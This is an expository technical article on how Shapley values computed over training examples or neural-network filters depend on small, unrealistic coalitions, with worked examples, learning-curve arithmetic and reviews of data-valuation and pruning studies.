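# Unrealistic coalitions when Shapley values are computed over training examples or neurons

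## Coalitions of training examples and coalitions of neurons

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s. Each member receives the average amount by which its arrival raises the group's output, taken over every set of other members it could have joined. Economists apply the rule to shared profits and costs. Machine learning researchers adopted it to measure how much of a model's behaviour a given part of the system accounts for. They applied it first to input features, such as the pixels of an image, and then to training examples and internal components such as neurons. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets out these uses in a single table.

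Shapley values computed over training examples or neurons include coalitions that nobody would use in practice, such as a model trained on six examples out of a thousand or a network with all but six of its neurons switched off. The performance of these models still affects the average, and so affects a score that the user reads as a fact about the finished model. Whether that reading is justified depends on how much of the score comes from such coalitions and on how the resulting models behave.

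### The Shapley value as an average

*Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) defines a cooperative game as a finite set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. Game theorists call a subset a coalition. In machine learning, the players are whatever receives a score, here called units. The utility of a coalition, $v(S)$, is usually a measure of performance such as accuracy on a test set.

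The marginal contribution of unit $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. A unit has $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the others, and they can differ wildly. The Shapley value combines them into one number:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of size $|S|$ that lack $i$, so dividing by it gives an average within each size. The factor $1/n$ then averages over the $n$ possible sizes, from zero to $n-1$, so each size gets the same total weight regardless of how many coalitions have that size.

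Equivalently, the Shapley value of $i$ is the mean change in utility when $i$ is added, taken over all $n!$ orders in which the units can be added one at a time. If exactly the members of a coalition $S$ come before $i$, the earlier units can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the later ones in $(n-1-|S|)!$ ways. The product divided by $n!$ is the weight that the formula above gives to $S$. This also explains the equal weights, since $i$ is equally likely to take any position in a random order. The number of coalitions doubles with every unit added, so for large games people estimate Shapley values by averaging over a sample of orders.

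### Three units

Suppose there are three units, A, B and C, and that $v=1$ if C is present with at least one of A and B, and $v=0$ otherwise. This is the textbook "glove game", which Stern and Tettenhorst use as their running example. C owns a left glove, A and B each own a right glove, and only a pair has any value. The table gives each unit's marginal contribution in each of the six orders.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
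|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A simpler measure of a unit is its leave-one-out score, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, the drop in value when the unit is removed from the full set. This drop is also one of the marginal contributions in the Shapley average. In the three-unit game, the leave-one-out scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Removing A doesn't lower the value because B is still there, and vice versa.

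The two sets of scores disagree about A, and both have some merit. Leave-one-out correctly shows that the full system works without A. But B also scores zero, and a user who deletes both units because of their scores reduces the utility to 0. A's Shapley value of 1/6 reflects that A would matter if B were gone. Adding A raises the utility from 0 to 1 only when C is the only unit present, so A's entire score comes from a comparison that starts with two of the three units missing.

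### Two axioms with a condition on every coalition

Shapley did not pick this average for its looks. He proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, which most authors now state as four:

- Efficiency: the scores of all units add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $i$ and $j$ receive equal scores.
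- Null player: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $i$ receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each unit's score in it is the same weighted sum of its scores in those two.

In machine learning, the utility of the empty coalition is often above zero. For example, a classifier that has learned nothing still guesses right half the time on two equally common classes. Efficiency then requires the scores to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, which is how Zhang and colleagues write the axiom for input features. Leave-one-out scores do not satisfy efficiency in general. They happen to sum to 1 in the three-unit game, but in a game where two units are worth 1 together and 0 individually, each scores 1 and the sum is 2.

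Linearity is the most practical of the four properties. Test accuracy is an average over test examples, so one can compute a unit's score for each test example separately and average the results.

Symmetry and the null-player condition both apply only when a requirement is met for every coalition. With a thousand units, $i$ is a null player only if $2^{999}$ equations all hold, so one exception disqualifies it. Unit A in the game above is not a null player because adding it to C alone changes the result, even though the full system works just as well without it. Similarly, two units that are perfect substitutes in the full system may receive different scores if they behave differently in some coalition of three or four.

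The Shapley axioms themselves include conditions on all coalitions, and applications to neural networks keep them. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which scores the units of neural networks, states the symmetry axiom for players who contribute equally "to every possible coalition". Shapley's own list had three axioms, with the null-player condition folded into efficiency, whose premise also covers all coalitions. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, if some set $T$ satisfies $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$ for every coalition $S$, then the members of $T$ share exactly $v(T)$ between them.

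These problems don't arise in a game where every coalition could form, such as one in which any two of three glove owners can meet. In machine learning, researchers have to define $v(S)$ for coalitions that leave out most of the units, and they do this very differently for training examples and for neurons.

### When the units are training examples

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed the score now known as Data Shapley in *What is your data worth?*. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proposed the same idea in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, motivated mainly by paying the people who supply data. The game consists of a fixed training set, a learning algorithm that turns any set of examples into a predictor, and a performance score that assigns a number to any predictor.

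To find $v(S)$, one trains a model from scratch on only the examples in $S$ and tests it. A single marginal contribution takes two training runs, one with example $i$ and one without. Each coalition therefore produces a model with its own parameters. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a small neural network trained on the records of a thousand patients to predict heart disease. Computing the patients' exact Shapley values would require training $2^{1000}$ networks.

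*Local Shapley* (2026) describes the standard formulation, in which the training procedure and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns) stay the same for every coalition, so that any difference in utility comes from the choice of examples alone. This is sound experimental practice, but it means that settings chosen for a thousand patients are also used when training on four.

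The three-unit game applies fairly directly to training examples. Let A and B be two nearly identical photographs of a cat, and C the only photograph of a dog. A learner that needs one photograph of each animal to tell them apart succeeds with C and at least one of A and B.

How unrealistic small coalitions are depends on the unit being scored. In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 health centres instead of single patients, using data from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their training set for colon cancer held 3,180 patients, an average of about 145 per centre. A coalition of one centre is therefore like a small study that a medical researcher might actually run, though perhaps a poor one, whereas a classifier trained on one patient has no contrast between sick and healthy people to learn from.

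### When the units are neurons

The following year, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the method to the filters of convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Each filter is a small set of weights that responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image. The two test cases were Inception-v3, which had 17,216 filters and sorted photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection, and SqueezeNet, which had 2,976 filters and was used to classify gender from photographs of faces.

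In this game, the network is trained before any coalition is formed. To find $v(S)$, one leaves the filters in $S$ alone, fixes the output of every other filter at its mean over a set of validation images (one of several possible replacements), and measures the network's performance. The fixed filters give the same output for every image, so they no longer pass on information about it. All the weights keep their trained values because, according to Ghorbani and Zou, even light further training for each $S$ would take far too much computation.

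Here A and B might be two filters that both respond to fur, and C a later filter that needs a signal from at least one of them. The arithmetic is the same as with the photographs, but the models are very different. A predictor trained on photograph C alone has parameters suited to the data it had. A network cut down to filter C has parameters that were trained while A and B were working, and it has not been retrained without them. When a small coalition performs poorly, the cause is therefore too little data in the first game and the lack of retraining in the second.

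Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to features, data and components differs mainly in perspective, because all three share techniques such as Shapley averaging. This is true of the formula but less true of the meaning of $v(S)$, which describes an intact model with an altered input for features, a newly trained model for data, and a damaged model for components. The list of possible units also keeps growing. *SHAPE* (2026) scores the experts in mixture-of-experts language models, where a routing mechanism chooses a few of these subnetworks for each piece of input. Such a model always runs on a coalition of experts, so partial coalitions are normal for it, which is not the case for ordinary neurons or training examples.

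### One deployed model, many hypothetical ones

People who compute these scores generally want to know which examples hurt the deployed model or which filters make it biased. That model has all $n$ units, which is true of only one of the $2^n$ coalitions. Near-full coalitions lack so few units that their models resemble the deployed one, but the Shapley average gives them no extra weight for this resemblance.

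The gap is wider still with training data, because even the full coalition does not determine a particular model. Training involves randomness, so two runs on the same examples can produce different parameters. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores based on retraining are the same for every model the algorithm might produce, and so cannot be about the specific model that one run produced. These scores describe a learning procedure applied to a dataset. That could suit a data market, where the buyer may train many models, but it is a poor basis for explaining why a particular deployed model made a mistake.

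When Shapley values are computed over neurons, every coalition at least uses the deployed model's trained weights, and the scores do reflect something about that model. Ghorbani and Zou found that disabling the 10 filters of Inception-v3 with the highest Shapley values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 cut it to 8%, whereas disabling 20 random filters made no difference. All the networks in that test kept more than 99.8% of their filters. The result is good evidence that the top-ranked filters matter when the network is nearly complete, but it doesn't show whether networks with only a few dozen working filters should be included in the average.

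Suppose A and B in the three-unit game are replaced with 999 interchangeable units, any one of which is enough when combined with C. Each of the 999 has a Shapley value of 1/999,000, all of which comes from being added to C alone. If the units are photographs, that value depends entirely on the difference between a classifier trained on one photograph and a classifier trained on two.

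## Which coalition sizes supply the credit

With a thousand photographs, the Shapley average covers a thousand coalition sizes, and the step from a classifier trained on one photograph to a classifier trained on two happens at just one of them. That step can still matter to the average, because in a typical learning problem most of the change in utility comes while the coalition is still very small.

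### Every size has the same weight

The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the plain average of $\Delta_i(0), \dots, \Delta_i(n-1)$, where $\Delta_i(k)$ is the marginal contribution of unit $i$ averaged over all coalitions of $k$ other units.

In *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023) call all the coalitions of one size a "layer" and estimate each layer separately. The weights are easy to picture using a sampling method described in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026), which draws a size between 0 and $n-1$ and then a random coalition of that size.

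With a thousand units, coalitions of 0 to 99 units make up a tenth of the draws and so carry a tenth of the weight in the average. Sizes 990 to 999, where the model lacks fewer than ten units once $i$ has joined, carry only a hundredth. The leave-one-out score has a weight of one thousandth, as does the marginal contribution to the empty coalition. That single contribution therefore has as much weight as the contributions to all of the roughly $10^{299}$ coalitions of 499 other units combined. Sampling uniformly from all coalitions would almost never produce a small one.

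### Credit follows the slope of mean utility

Even with its full weight, a coalition size adds nothing to the scores if adding a unit to coalitions of that size doesn't change their utility. To find which sizes supply the credit, let $g(k)$ be the mean utility of all coalitions of size $k$, so that $g(0)=v(\emptyset)$ and $g(n)=v(N)$. For training examples, $g$ is a learning curve, which shows mean accuracy against training set size. For neurons, $g(k)$ is the trained network's mean accuracy when only $k$ randomly chosen neurons still work.

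Now add the units in a random order. The first $k$ arrivals are equally likely to be any coalition of size $k$, so their expected utility is $g(k)$, and after one more arrival it is $g(k+1)$. The newcomer's marginal contribution is the difference. Summed over all units, the credit earned at size $k$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in N}\Delta_i(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Direct counting gives the same result. In the sum of the $\Delta_i(k)$, each coalition of size $k+1$ appears $k+1$ times, once for every member that could have arrived last, with weight $1/\binom{n-1}{k}$. Since $(k+1)\binom{n}{k+1}=n\binom{n-1}{k}$, these terms sum to $n\,g(k+1)$. Each coalition of size $k$ appears $n-k$ times with the same weight and a minus sign. Since $(n-k)\binom{n}{k}=n\binom{n-1}{k}$, those terms sum to $-n\,g(k)$. Dividing by $n$ gives the identity.

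The three-unit game can be used to check this. Single units are worth nothing and two of the three pairs are worth 1, so $g$ is 0, 0, 2/3 and 1 for sizes 0 to 3. Two thirds of the credit should therefore come from units joining a coalition of size 1, and one third from units joining a coalition of size 2. This matches the table of six orders, where the second arrival earns the point in four orders and the third arrival in two.

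The credit summed over all sizes is $g(n)-g(0)$, because the intermediate values of $g$ cancel. This is the efficiency axiom, which also explains the equal weights. If size $k$ had weight $w_k$ instead of $1/n$, the total would be $n\sum_k w_k\,[g(k+1)-g(k)]$, and the intermediate values would cancel in every game only if all the weights were equal. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2022) also trace the uniform weights to efficiency, and they doubt that these weights are the best choice for data.

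Plotting $g$ takes almost no extra computation. Anyone who estimates Shapley values from complete random orders has already computed the utility after each arrival and only needs to average it.

### A learning curve

In a hypothetical learning curve, a classifier that sorts images into ten classes has 10% accuracy with no data and 95% with the full training set, so there are 85 percentage points of credit to divide among the training examples.

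| Share of the training set | Mean accuracy | Credit so far, in points | Share of all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 60% | 50 | 59% |
| 10% | 85% | 75 | 88% |
| 100% | 95% | 85 | 100% |

The smallest 1% of coalition sizes supply about 59% of the credit, and the smallest 10% supply 88%. The models trained at the largest 1% of sizes are most like the deployed one, and they have 1% of the weight. If each further example keeps helping less than the one before, these sizes supply at most 0.11 points, or 0.13% of the credit.

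I-shaped or not, a curve made up for the purpose proves little, so it helps to have a game whose curve one can calculate.

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) analyses a training set divided into clusters, in which a coalition's value rises by a fixed amount for each cluster it includes an example from. An example therefore receives credit only when it is the first from its cluster to be added. With ten equally valuable clusters of a hundred examples each, ten random examples cover 65% of the clusters on average, so the smallest 1% of coalition sizes supply 65% of the credit. The smallest 5% supply more than 99%.

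Real learning curves are less regular than the invented one. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected curves for standard learning algorithms on 265 datasets and tested whether accuracy kept improving with diminishing returns. About 14% of the curves significantly violated this pattern, as did 28% of those for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. These figures are conservative because the test counts a violation only when the evidence for it is strong. On some curves, the error rises to a peak before falling again. Wherever it rises, $g$ falls and the examples jointly receive negative credit. The smallest training sets in the database have 16 examples, so it doesn't show what happens at smaller sizes, where the invented curve is steepest.

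### A network that breaks down

Suppose a trained network has an accuracy of 74% with all its filters, 10% after a random tenth of them are removed, and close to zero with none. These numbers resemble those of Inception-v3, whose accuracy Ghorbani and Zou found to collapse when about a tenth of its filters were removed at random. Of the 74 points of credit, 64 (about 86%) come from adding filters to coalitions that already contain at least 90% of them.

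Networks with only a few dozen working filters hardly affect the total credit, although they are the obvious ones to object to, because their accuracy is near zero with or without the added filter. A coalition size at which no filter makes any difference adds a zero to every filter's average, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The scores depend mostly on the range of sizes over which accuracy collapses.

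How much of that credit comes from near-full coalitions depends on how accuracy falls as filters are disabled. If it falls in a straight line, the largest 1% of coalition sizes supply 6.4 points, or about 9% of the total. If it holds up for a while and then collapses, they supply almost nothing. With a straight-line fall, disabling 20 random filters out of 17,216 would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points, but Ghorbani and Zou saw no change. Accuracy may therefore stay flat at first, though 20 filters are too few to show much about the rest of the range.

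Newer pruning experiments also find a threshold, but most of them don't measure $g$. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that language models specialised for mathematics or programming decline mildly until about 15–20% of the network is gone, then much more steeply. Pruning methods usually choose what to remove, while $g$ is an average over random removals, and that choice can greatly change the result. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, the language model Mixtral lost 14% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems when the 70 least important of its 256 experts were removed, and all of it when the 40 most important were removed.

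The problem with unrealistic coalitions therefore differs between the two settings. Data scores depend mainly on models trained on very little data, while neuron scores depend mainly on networks that still have most of their parts but are breaking down. Leaving out the smallest tenth of coalition sizes would remove 88% of the credit in the learning-curve example. In the network example, it would remove at most 14%, provided accuracy never falls as filters are added.

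### Single units can differ from the total

The slope of $g$ is the average marginal contribution over all units. It can be zero when some units contribute positively and others negatively, and close to zero when only a few units matter. For example, disabling the top ten filters of Inception-v3 together lowers its accuracy by 36 points. If each contributed 3.6 points in a nearly full network and the other filters contributed nothing, the average over all 17,216 filters would be a slope of 0.002 points per added filter, which is too small to see on a plot.

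The game with 999 interchangeable units and one indispensable unit C has a different problem. From size 2 onwards, $g(k)$ is $k/1000$, the probability that a random coalition of size $k$ includes C. The total credit is spread almost evenly over the sizes, but nearly all of it goes to C, because the other 999 units receive none beyond size 1.

For training examples, some evidence suggests that individual differences also arise mostly in small coalitions. Kwon and Zou mislabelled 10% of the examples in sets of 200, then compared the marginal contributions of correctly and wrongly labelled examples at each coalition size. The gap was clear in small coalitions and vanished in large ones. Above size 150, the two groups overlapped in all four datasets they plotted. A theoretical result from Watson and colleagues is consistent with this. They show that, for well-behaved losses such as that of regularised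 logistic regression, adding one example to a model trained on $k$ others changes the test loss by at most a constant divided by $k$. This is only an upper bound, and they conclude only that small coalitions "may be the main contributors".

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, analyze games in which each unit is one owner's whole dataset. They assume that utility depends smoothly on the mix of data and that the other owners are random draws from one population. An owner's contribution at coalition size $k$ is then roughly proportional to $c_i/k$, where $c_i$ measures how far that owner's data differ from the population average in a direction that affects utility. Under this formula, with a thousand owners, sizes 1 to 10 supply 39% of an owner's score, sizes 1 to 100 supply 69%, and the ten largest sizes supply 0.13%.

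Because $c_i$ is a deviation from the average, it is positive for some owners and negative for others, and these terms cancel across the population when weighted by dataset size. The individual gains and losses therefore do not appear in $g$. The approximation is weakest for small $k$, where a coalition is too small to resemble the population, so the 39% is only a rough figure.

An example's effect can change with coalition size. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that examples contributing more to large coalitions can be very bad in small ones. An average dominated by small coalitions may therefore rank these examples low for reasons that don't apply to the deployed model.

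### Accuracy and loss give different answers

The 87% figure for the network depends on measuring utility by accuracy, which has little room to fall once a network has failed, whereas a loss can keep rising. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed random neurons from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, without retraining it. They measured its accuracy at choosing the right one of two names to complete a sentence, and its perplexity on simple stories. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so the last column below gives the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is that average loss.

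| Neurons removed | Accuracy | Perplexity | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 35.6% | 102 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 300 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 47.9% | 1,126 | 7.0 |

Each row with removals comes from a single random draw, so the table gives only a rough idea of $g$. Even so, the coalition sizes that supply the credit differ greatly between the three measures. By log-loss, 48% of the deterioration up to 70% removal happens over the first 30% of neurons removed, and the damage per neuron stays fairly steady. By perplexity, only 8% happens over that range, and 74% happens between 50% and 70% removal. Accuracy is already below chance with 30% of the neurons removed, and it moves back towards chance as more are removed. Shapley values credit neurons for the change when they are added, and accuracy falls from 47.9% to 35.6% as neurons return to the broken network, so they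 jointly receive negative credit over those sizes.

The choice between perplexity and its logarithm also matters in heavily pruned networks. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports perplexity for OPT-125M, another small language model, after its smallest weights are deleted. As the share of deleted weights goes from 70% to 90%, perplexity rises from 3,855 to 6,513, but log-loss rises by only about 0.5, compared with about 3 between 50% and 70%. These deletions remove individual weights chosen by size rather than random units, but the same arithmetic applies to $g$. A Shapley score based on perplexity would give far more credit to changes in an already ruined network than one based on log-loss would.

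## Models trained on a handful of examples

If the smallest coalitions account for most of a training example's score, the score depends largely on what a learning algorithm can do with five or ten examples. A neural network may learn nothing from so few, but some simpler classifiers learn enough that tiny coalitions work well for detecting mislabeled examples.

### Missing classes and unsuitable settings

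A tiny training set may lack a class. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease. Ten patients drawn at random from a large dataset include no sick ones 35% of the time, and a model trained on them cannot learn what the disease looks like. With ten equally common classes, only about one in 2,750 random sets of ten examples includes every class.

A coalition of one example has only one class, and some software cannot train on it. For example, logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, stops with an error. Whoever computes the Shapley values then has to make up a utility for that coalition.

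Training settings chosen for the full dataset can also leave small coalitions undertrained. Watson and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN) for 20 or 30 passes over its training set, updating the weights after each example. With all 100 examples, that comes to 2,000 or 3,000 updates. A coalition of ten gets 200 or 300 at the same learning rate, so training may end while the network is still close to its random starting weights. Someone who had only ten examples would probably train for more passes or pick a simpler model.

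### The utility of having no data

The formula also requires a value for $v(\emptyset)$, which no training run can provide. Kwon and Zou use the performance of the best constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every input. Watson and colleagues think the empty coalition makes no sense for data, so they set each example's contribution to it at zero.

The value of $v(\emptyset)$ appears once in each example's score, with weight $1/n$, so raising it by $c$ lowers every score by $c/n$. With a thousand examples and a final accuracy of 95%, changing $v(\emptyset)$ from 0 to 50% lowers the average score from 0.00095 to 0.00045. The ranking stays the same, but every example that scored between 0 and 0.0005 now has a negative score. Anyone who discards examples with negative scores, as Kwon and Zou do in one of their tests, would then discard these too.

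Setting the whole contribution to zero can also change the ranking, because it removes $v(\{i\})$, which differs between examples. Suppose 80% of patients are healthy and a model trained on one patient gives everyone that patient's diagnosis. The model is 80% accurate if the patient is healthy and 20% accurate if the patient is sick. With $n=100$, this difference alone puts the sick patient's score 0.006 below the healthy one's. If the full model is 95% accurate and $v(\emptyset)$ is 80%, the average score is only 0.0015. This penalty comes from a model that nobody would train, although the sick patient's score may recover some of it at the next size, where that patient can be the first to add a second class.

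### Ten examples, a thousand runs

Watson and colleagues tested how much a CNN learns from ten examples. They trained it 1,000 times on the same ten examples, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and measured how much one extra example changed the loss.

Every loss was worse than random guessing, with or without the extra example. (The paper gives the guessing level for ten classes, although the CNN task it describes has two. If the loss is the usual log-loss, guessing gives a loss of 2.30 with ten classes and 0.69 with two, so any loss above the ten-class level is worse than guessing in both cases.) The extra example's marginal contribution had a mean of about −0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The final Shapley values for the same task are often between 0.0001 and 0.001.

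With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the mean is about 0.004, so the measured −0.003 is indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 19,600 pairs of training runs, for one example and one coalition.

Comparing 0.14 with the final scores exaggerates the problem somewhat. Each coalition size has weight $1/n$ in the average, here 1/100, so a single noisy measurement adds an error of about 0.0014 to the score. That is still larger than the scores themselves, but the error has no consistent direction, so averaging over enough coalitions and runs would remove it. This would leave the true mean contribution at this size, which may well be zero for every example if the network never learns anything. The experiment covers only one set of ten examples and one network, so it doesn't show at what size learning begins.

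### Small coalitions with a clear signal

Kwon and Zou reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They simulated datasets of 500 examples from simple statistical models, one for regression with ten features and one for classification with three. For each coalition size, they measured the signal-to-noise ratio of one example's average marginal contribution, which is its mean relative to its standard deviation over random draws of the other examples. The ratio generally fell as the coalitions grew.

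Part of the reason is that larger coalitions overlap more. Two random coalitions of five out of 499 examples rarely share a member, so averaging over many of them cancels out the peculiarities of each. Coalitions of 480 share nearly all their members, and at size 499 there is only one coalition, so there is nothing to average. Kwon and Zou's theorem about this variance covers only sizes well below $\sqrt{n}$, about 22 here, so the evidence for larger coalitions comes from the simulations.

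Kwon and Zou's test with flipped labels supports the same conclusion, since only the smaller coalitions separated right labels from wrong ones. They also used several scores to find the flipped labels among 200 examples from each of 15 datasets. They measured success by F1, which is 1 if a method flags all the mislabelled examples and no others.

| Score used to find wrong labels | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
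| Average that favours small coalitions | 0.458 |
| Marginal contribution to one other example | 0.442 |
| Shapley value | 0.411 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 |

The method in the second row uses only the step from a model trained on one example to a model trained on two. It still finds wrong labels better than the full Shapley average, and much better than leave-one-out.

Logistic regression trained on one example of each class draws a boundary between the two. If both labels are right, the boundary tends to classify other examples better than chance. If one label is wrong, the two examples usually come from the same class, and the boundary has little to do with the difference between the classes. Each model is poor, but every example can be paired with 199 others, and the average over all those pairs is informative.

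### Why the results differ

The two papers measure different kinds of noise. Watson and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the randomness of training. Kwon and Zou's main experiments use regularised logistic regression, which has a single best solution, so they have practically no noise of this kind. Their variation comes from which other examples are in the dataset. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) treats this second kind of variation as a separate problem, in which each draw of the data defines its own game with its own Shapley values.

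Kwon and Zou's tasks also avoid several problems of tiny training sets. They reduced every task to two classes and, for most of the datasets, balanced the classes by repeating examples of the rarer one. For the three image datasets, they used a network already trained on ImageNet to extract features from each picture, then reduced these to 32, so the classifier didn't have to learn visual features from raw pixels.

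How many examples count as few depends on how much the model has to learn. The score based on one other example beat the Shapley value on nine of the 15 datasets. Eight of those nine have at most 31 features, and the ninth has 171. The six datasets where it lost have between 32 and 101. Several of the gaps are within the margin of error, so the pattern is only rough, but it fits Kwon and Zou's explanation that training on so few examples often fails. A CNN that starts from raw pixels has far more to learn than any of these classifiers.

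Wrong labels are also easy to detect with small coalitions. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* attributes the Shapley value's success at finding corrupted examples to their being bad in every coalition they join. They should therefore be detectable at any coalition size at which training works. The same may not be true of correctly labelled examples, whose ranking may change as the training set grows. When Kwon and Zou deleted the lowest-scoring examples from the full set and retrained, the ordinary Shapley value did slightly better than the averages that favour small coalitions. They attributed this to the greater weight it gives large coalitions.

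### One example among k

Small coalitions strongly influence the scores because an example matters less as the coalition grows. *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Yang and colleagues, 2022) begins with the simplest case, an algorithm that picks the classifier with the fewest errors on its training set. One more example among $k$ can change this lowest error rate by at most $1/k$.

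That is a statement about training error, whereas scores usually depend on test performance. To get from one to the other, both of the Watson papers rely on uniform stability, a limit on how much the loss on any test example can change when one training example is removed. For a regularised model, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. If no example's loss has a gradient longer than $L$, adding one example to $k$ others changes the gradient of this objective by at most $2L/(k+1)$.
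2. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least $\lambda$, so its minimum moves by at most $2L/(\lambda(k+1))$.
3. The loss on any test example therefore changes by at most $2L^2/(\lambda(k+1))$.

The limit also affects which coalitions the 2022 method samples. If contributions at size $k$ lie within a range proportional to $1/k$, the number of samples needed for a given precision falls as $1/k^2$, so the method samples coalitions of 100 examples a hundredth as often as coalitions of 10. Both sizes still have the same weight in the score, but most of the models the method trains use very few examples.

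The argument is weaker for neural networks. They are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, for which the corresponding bound, even with convex losses, is $2L^2/k$ times the sum of all the step sizes. With a constant step size, one example per update and a fixed number of passes, the number of steps grows in proportion to $k$, so the bound doesn't shrink. An example's real effect may still shrink, but this theorem doesn't show it.

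Some data do not have diminishing returns. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) analyses questions that a model can answer only if its training data include all of several groups of facts. If a question needs four particular groups out of many, a random coalition with a share $s$ of all the groups includes all four with probability about $s^4$. Half of the credit then comes from coalitions that already contain more than 84% of the groups, and about 0.01% comes from the smallest tenth of coalition sizes.

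Even where the $1/k$ limit holds, an example's effect can change direction as the training set grows. For instance, a classifier of handwritten digits might be trained on an image of a 7 with a bar through its stem. If that image is the only 7 among ten examples, the model may learn that sevens have bars and misread ordinary ones. Among ten thousand examples, the same image may help the model read other barred sevens. The harm at small sizes can be much larger than the later benefit and so dominate the average over training-set sizes.

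This wouldn't happen under Tamine and colleagues' approximation, in which an owner's contribution shrinks as the coalition grows but never changes sign. Coalitions of every size then rank the owners the same way, and the differences between owners are larger in small coalitions. But they say the result doesn't cover utilities defined by complex training procedures, and their simulation trains no model, using a smooth function of the average data vector as its utility. It is an open question whether real networks come close to this approximation, and the ten-example experiment suggests they may not.

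### A learning algorithm or one trained model

When training is random, $v(S)$ could be the average performance over many runs on $S$ or the performance of a single run. Watson and colleagues (2023) discuss both. With the average, a score measures what an example adds to the models the algorithm tends to produce. To score examples for one released model, they suggest training a model on each coalition, with its members in the same order as in the original run. If the starting weights are also the same, $v(N)$ is the performance of the released model.

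Fixing the random choices makes the scores repeatable but doesn't make the small models more meaningful. In the ten-example experiment, it would amount to keeping one of the 1,000 marginal contributions and ignoring the rest. That contribution could easily be 0.1 or −0.1, and because it would be the same every time, the user would see no sign that it was arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues object that retraining-based scores do not describe any specific model. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, computes scores from a single training run instead. They still recommend the retraining version for questions about the learning process in general.

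The Shapley average has a fairly concrete meaning when the size of a buyer's dataset is unknown. Suppose a hospital is considering buying one patient's record out of a thousand. It already holds a random selection of the others, and is equally likely to hold any number of them from 0 to 999. The record's Shapley value is the hospital's expected gain from adding it. Small coalitions are realistic here because a hospital with six records is a possible customer. But a hospital known to have 900 records should care only about the record's contribution at that size, and its current model is closer to the deployed model than to one trained on six patients.

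### Starting from a pretrained model

Small coalitions are less unrealistic when training starts from a working pretrained model. The obvious utility for the empty coalition is then the performance of that model without further training. Training on ten examples only has to adjust the model, which is much easier than building one from random weights.

Watson and colleagues tested small coalitions with a pretrained version of their CNN, using 100 pictures of T-shirts and shirts. Scores from coalitions of about 20 examples had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Shapley estimates based on all sizes, and took about a quarter of the computing time. Without pretraining, they used coalitions of 33 to 67 examples and found a correlation of 0.91. The benefit of pretraining remains unclear because they did not compare the two networks at the same coalition size.

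The pretraining was also unusually close to the task, since the model made five passes over 1,000 other pictures of the same two kinds of clothing. Every model in the game was therefore trained on between 1,000 and 1,100 relevant examples, and the smallest coalition's model was trained on about 91% as many as the full coalition's.

The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes a related shortcut for language models, which computes data values with a simple classifier trained on the language model's internal representations, much as Kwon and Zou did with images. A simple classifier can learn something from a few examples if the representations are good. But the values then describe the classifier rather than the language model, and Wang and colleagues object that such stand-ins measure contributions to a different learning process.

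Using units larger than single examples also makes small coalitions more realistic. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), the units are whole datasets of human preferences between answers, and a coalition's utility depends on how a language model behaves after training on those datasets. Training on a coalition of one dataset is then an ordinary fine-tuning run that a developer might carry out.

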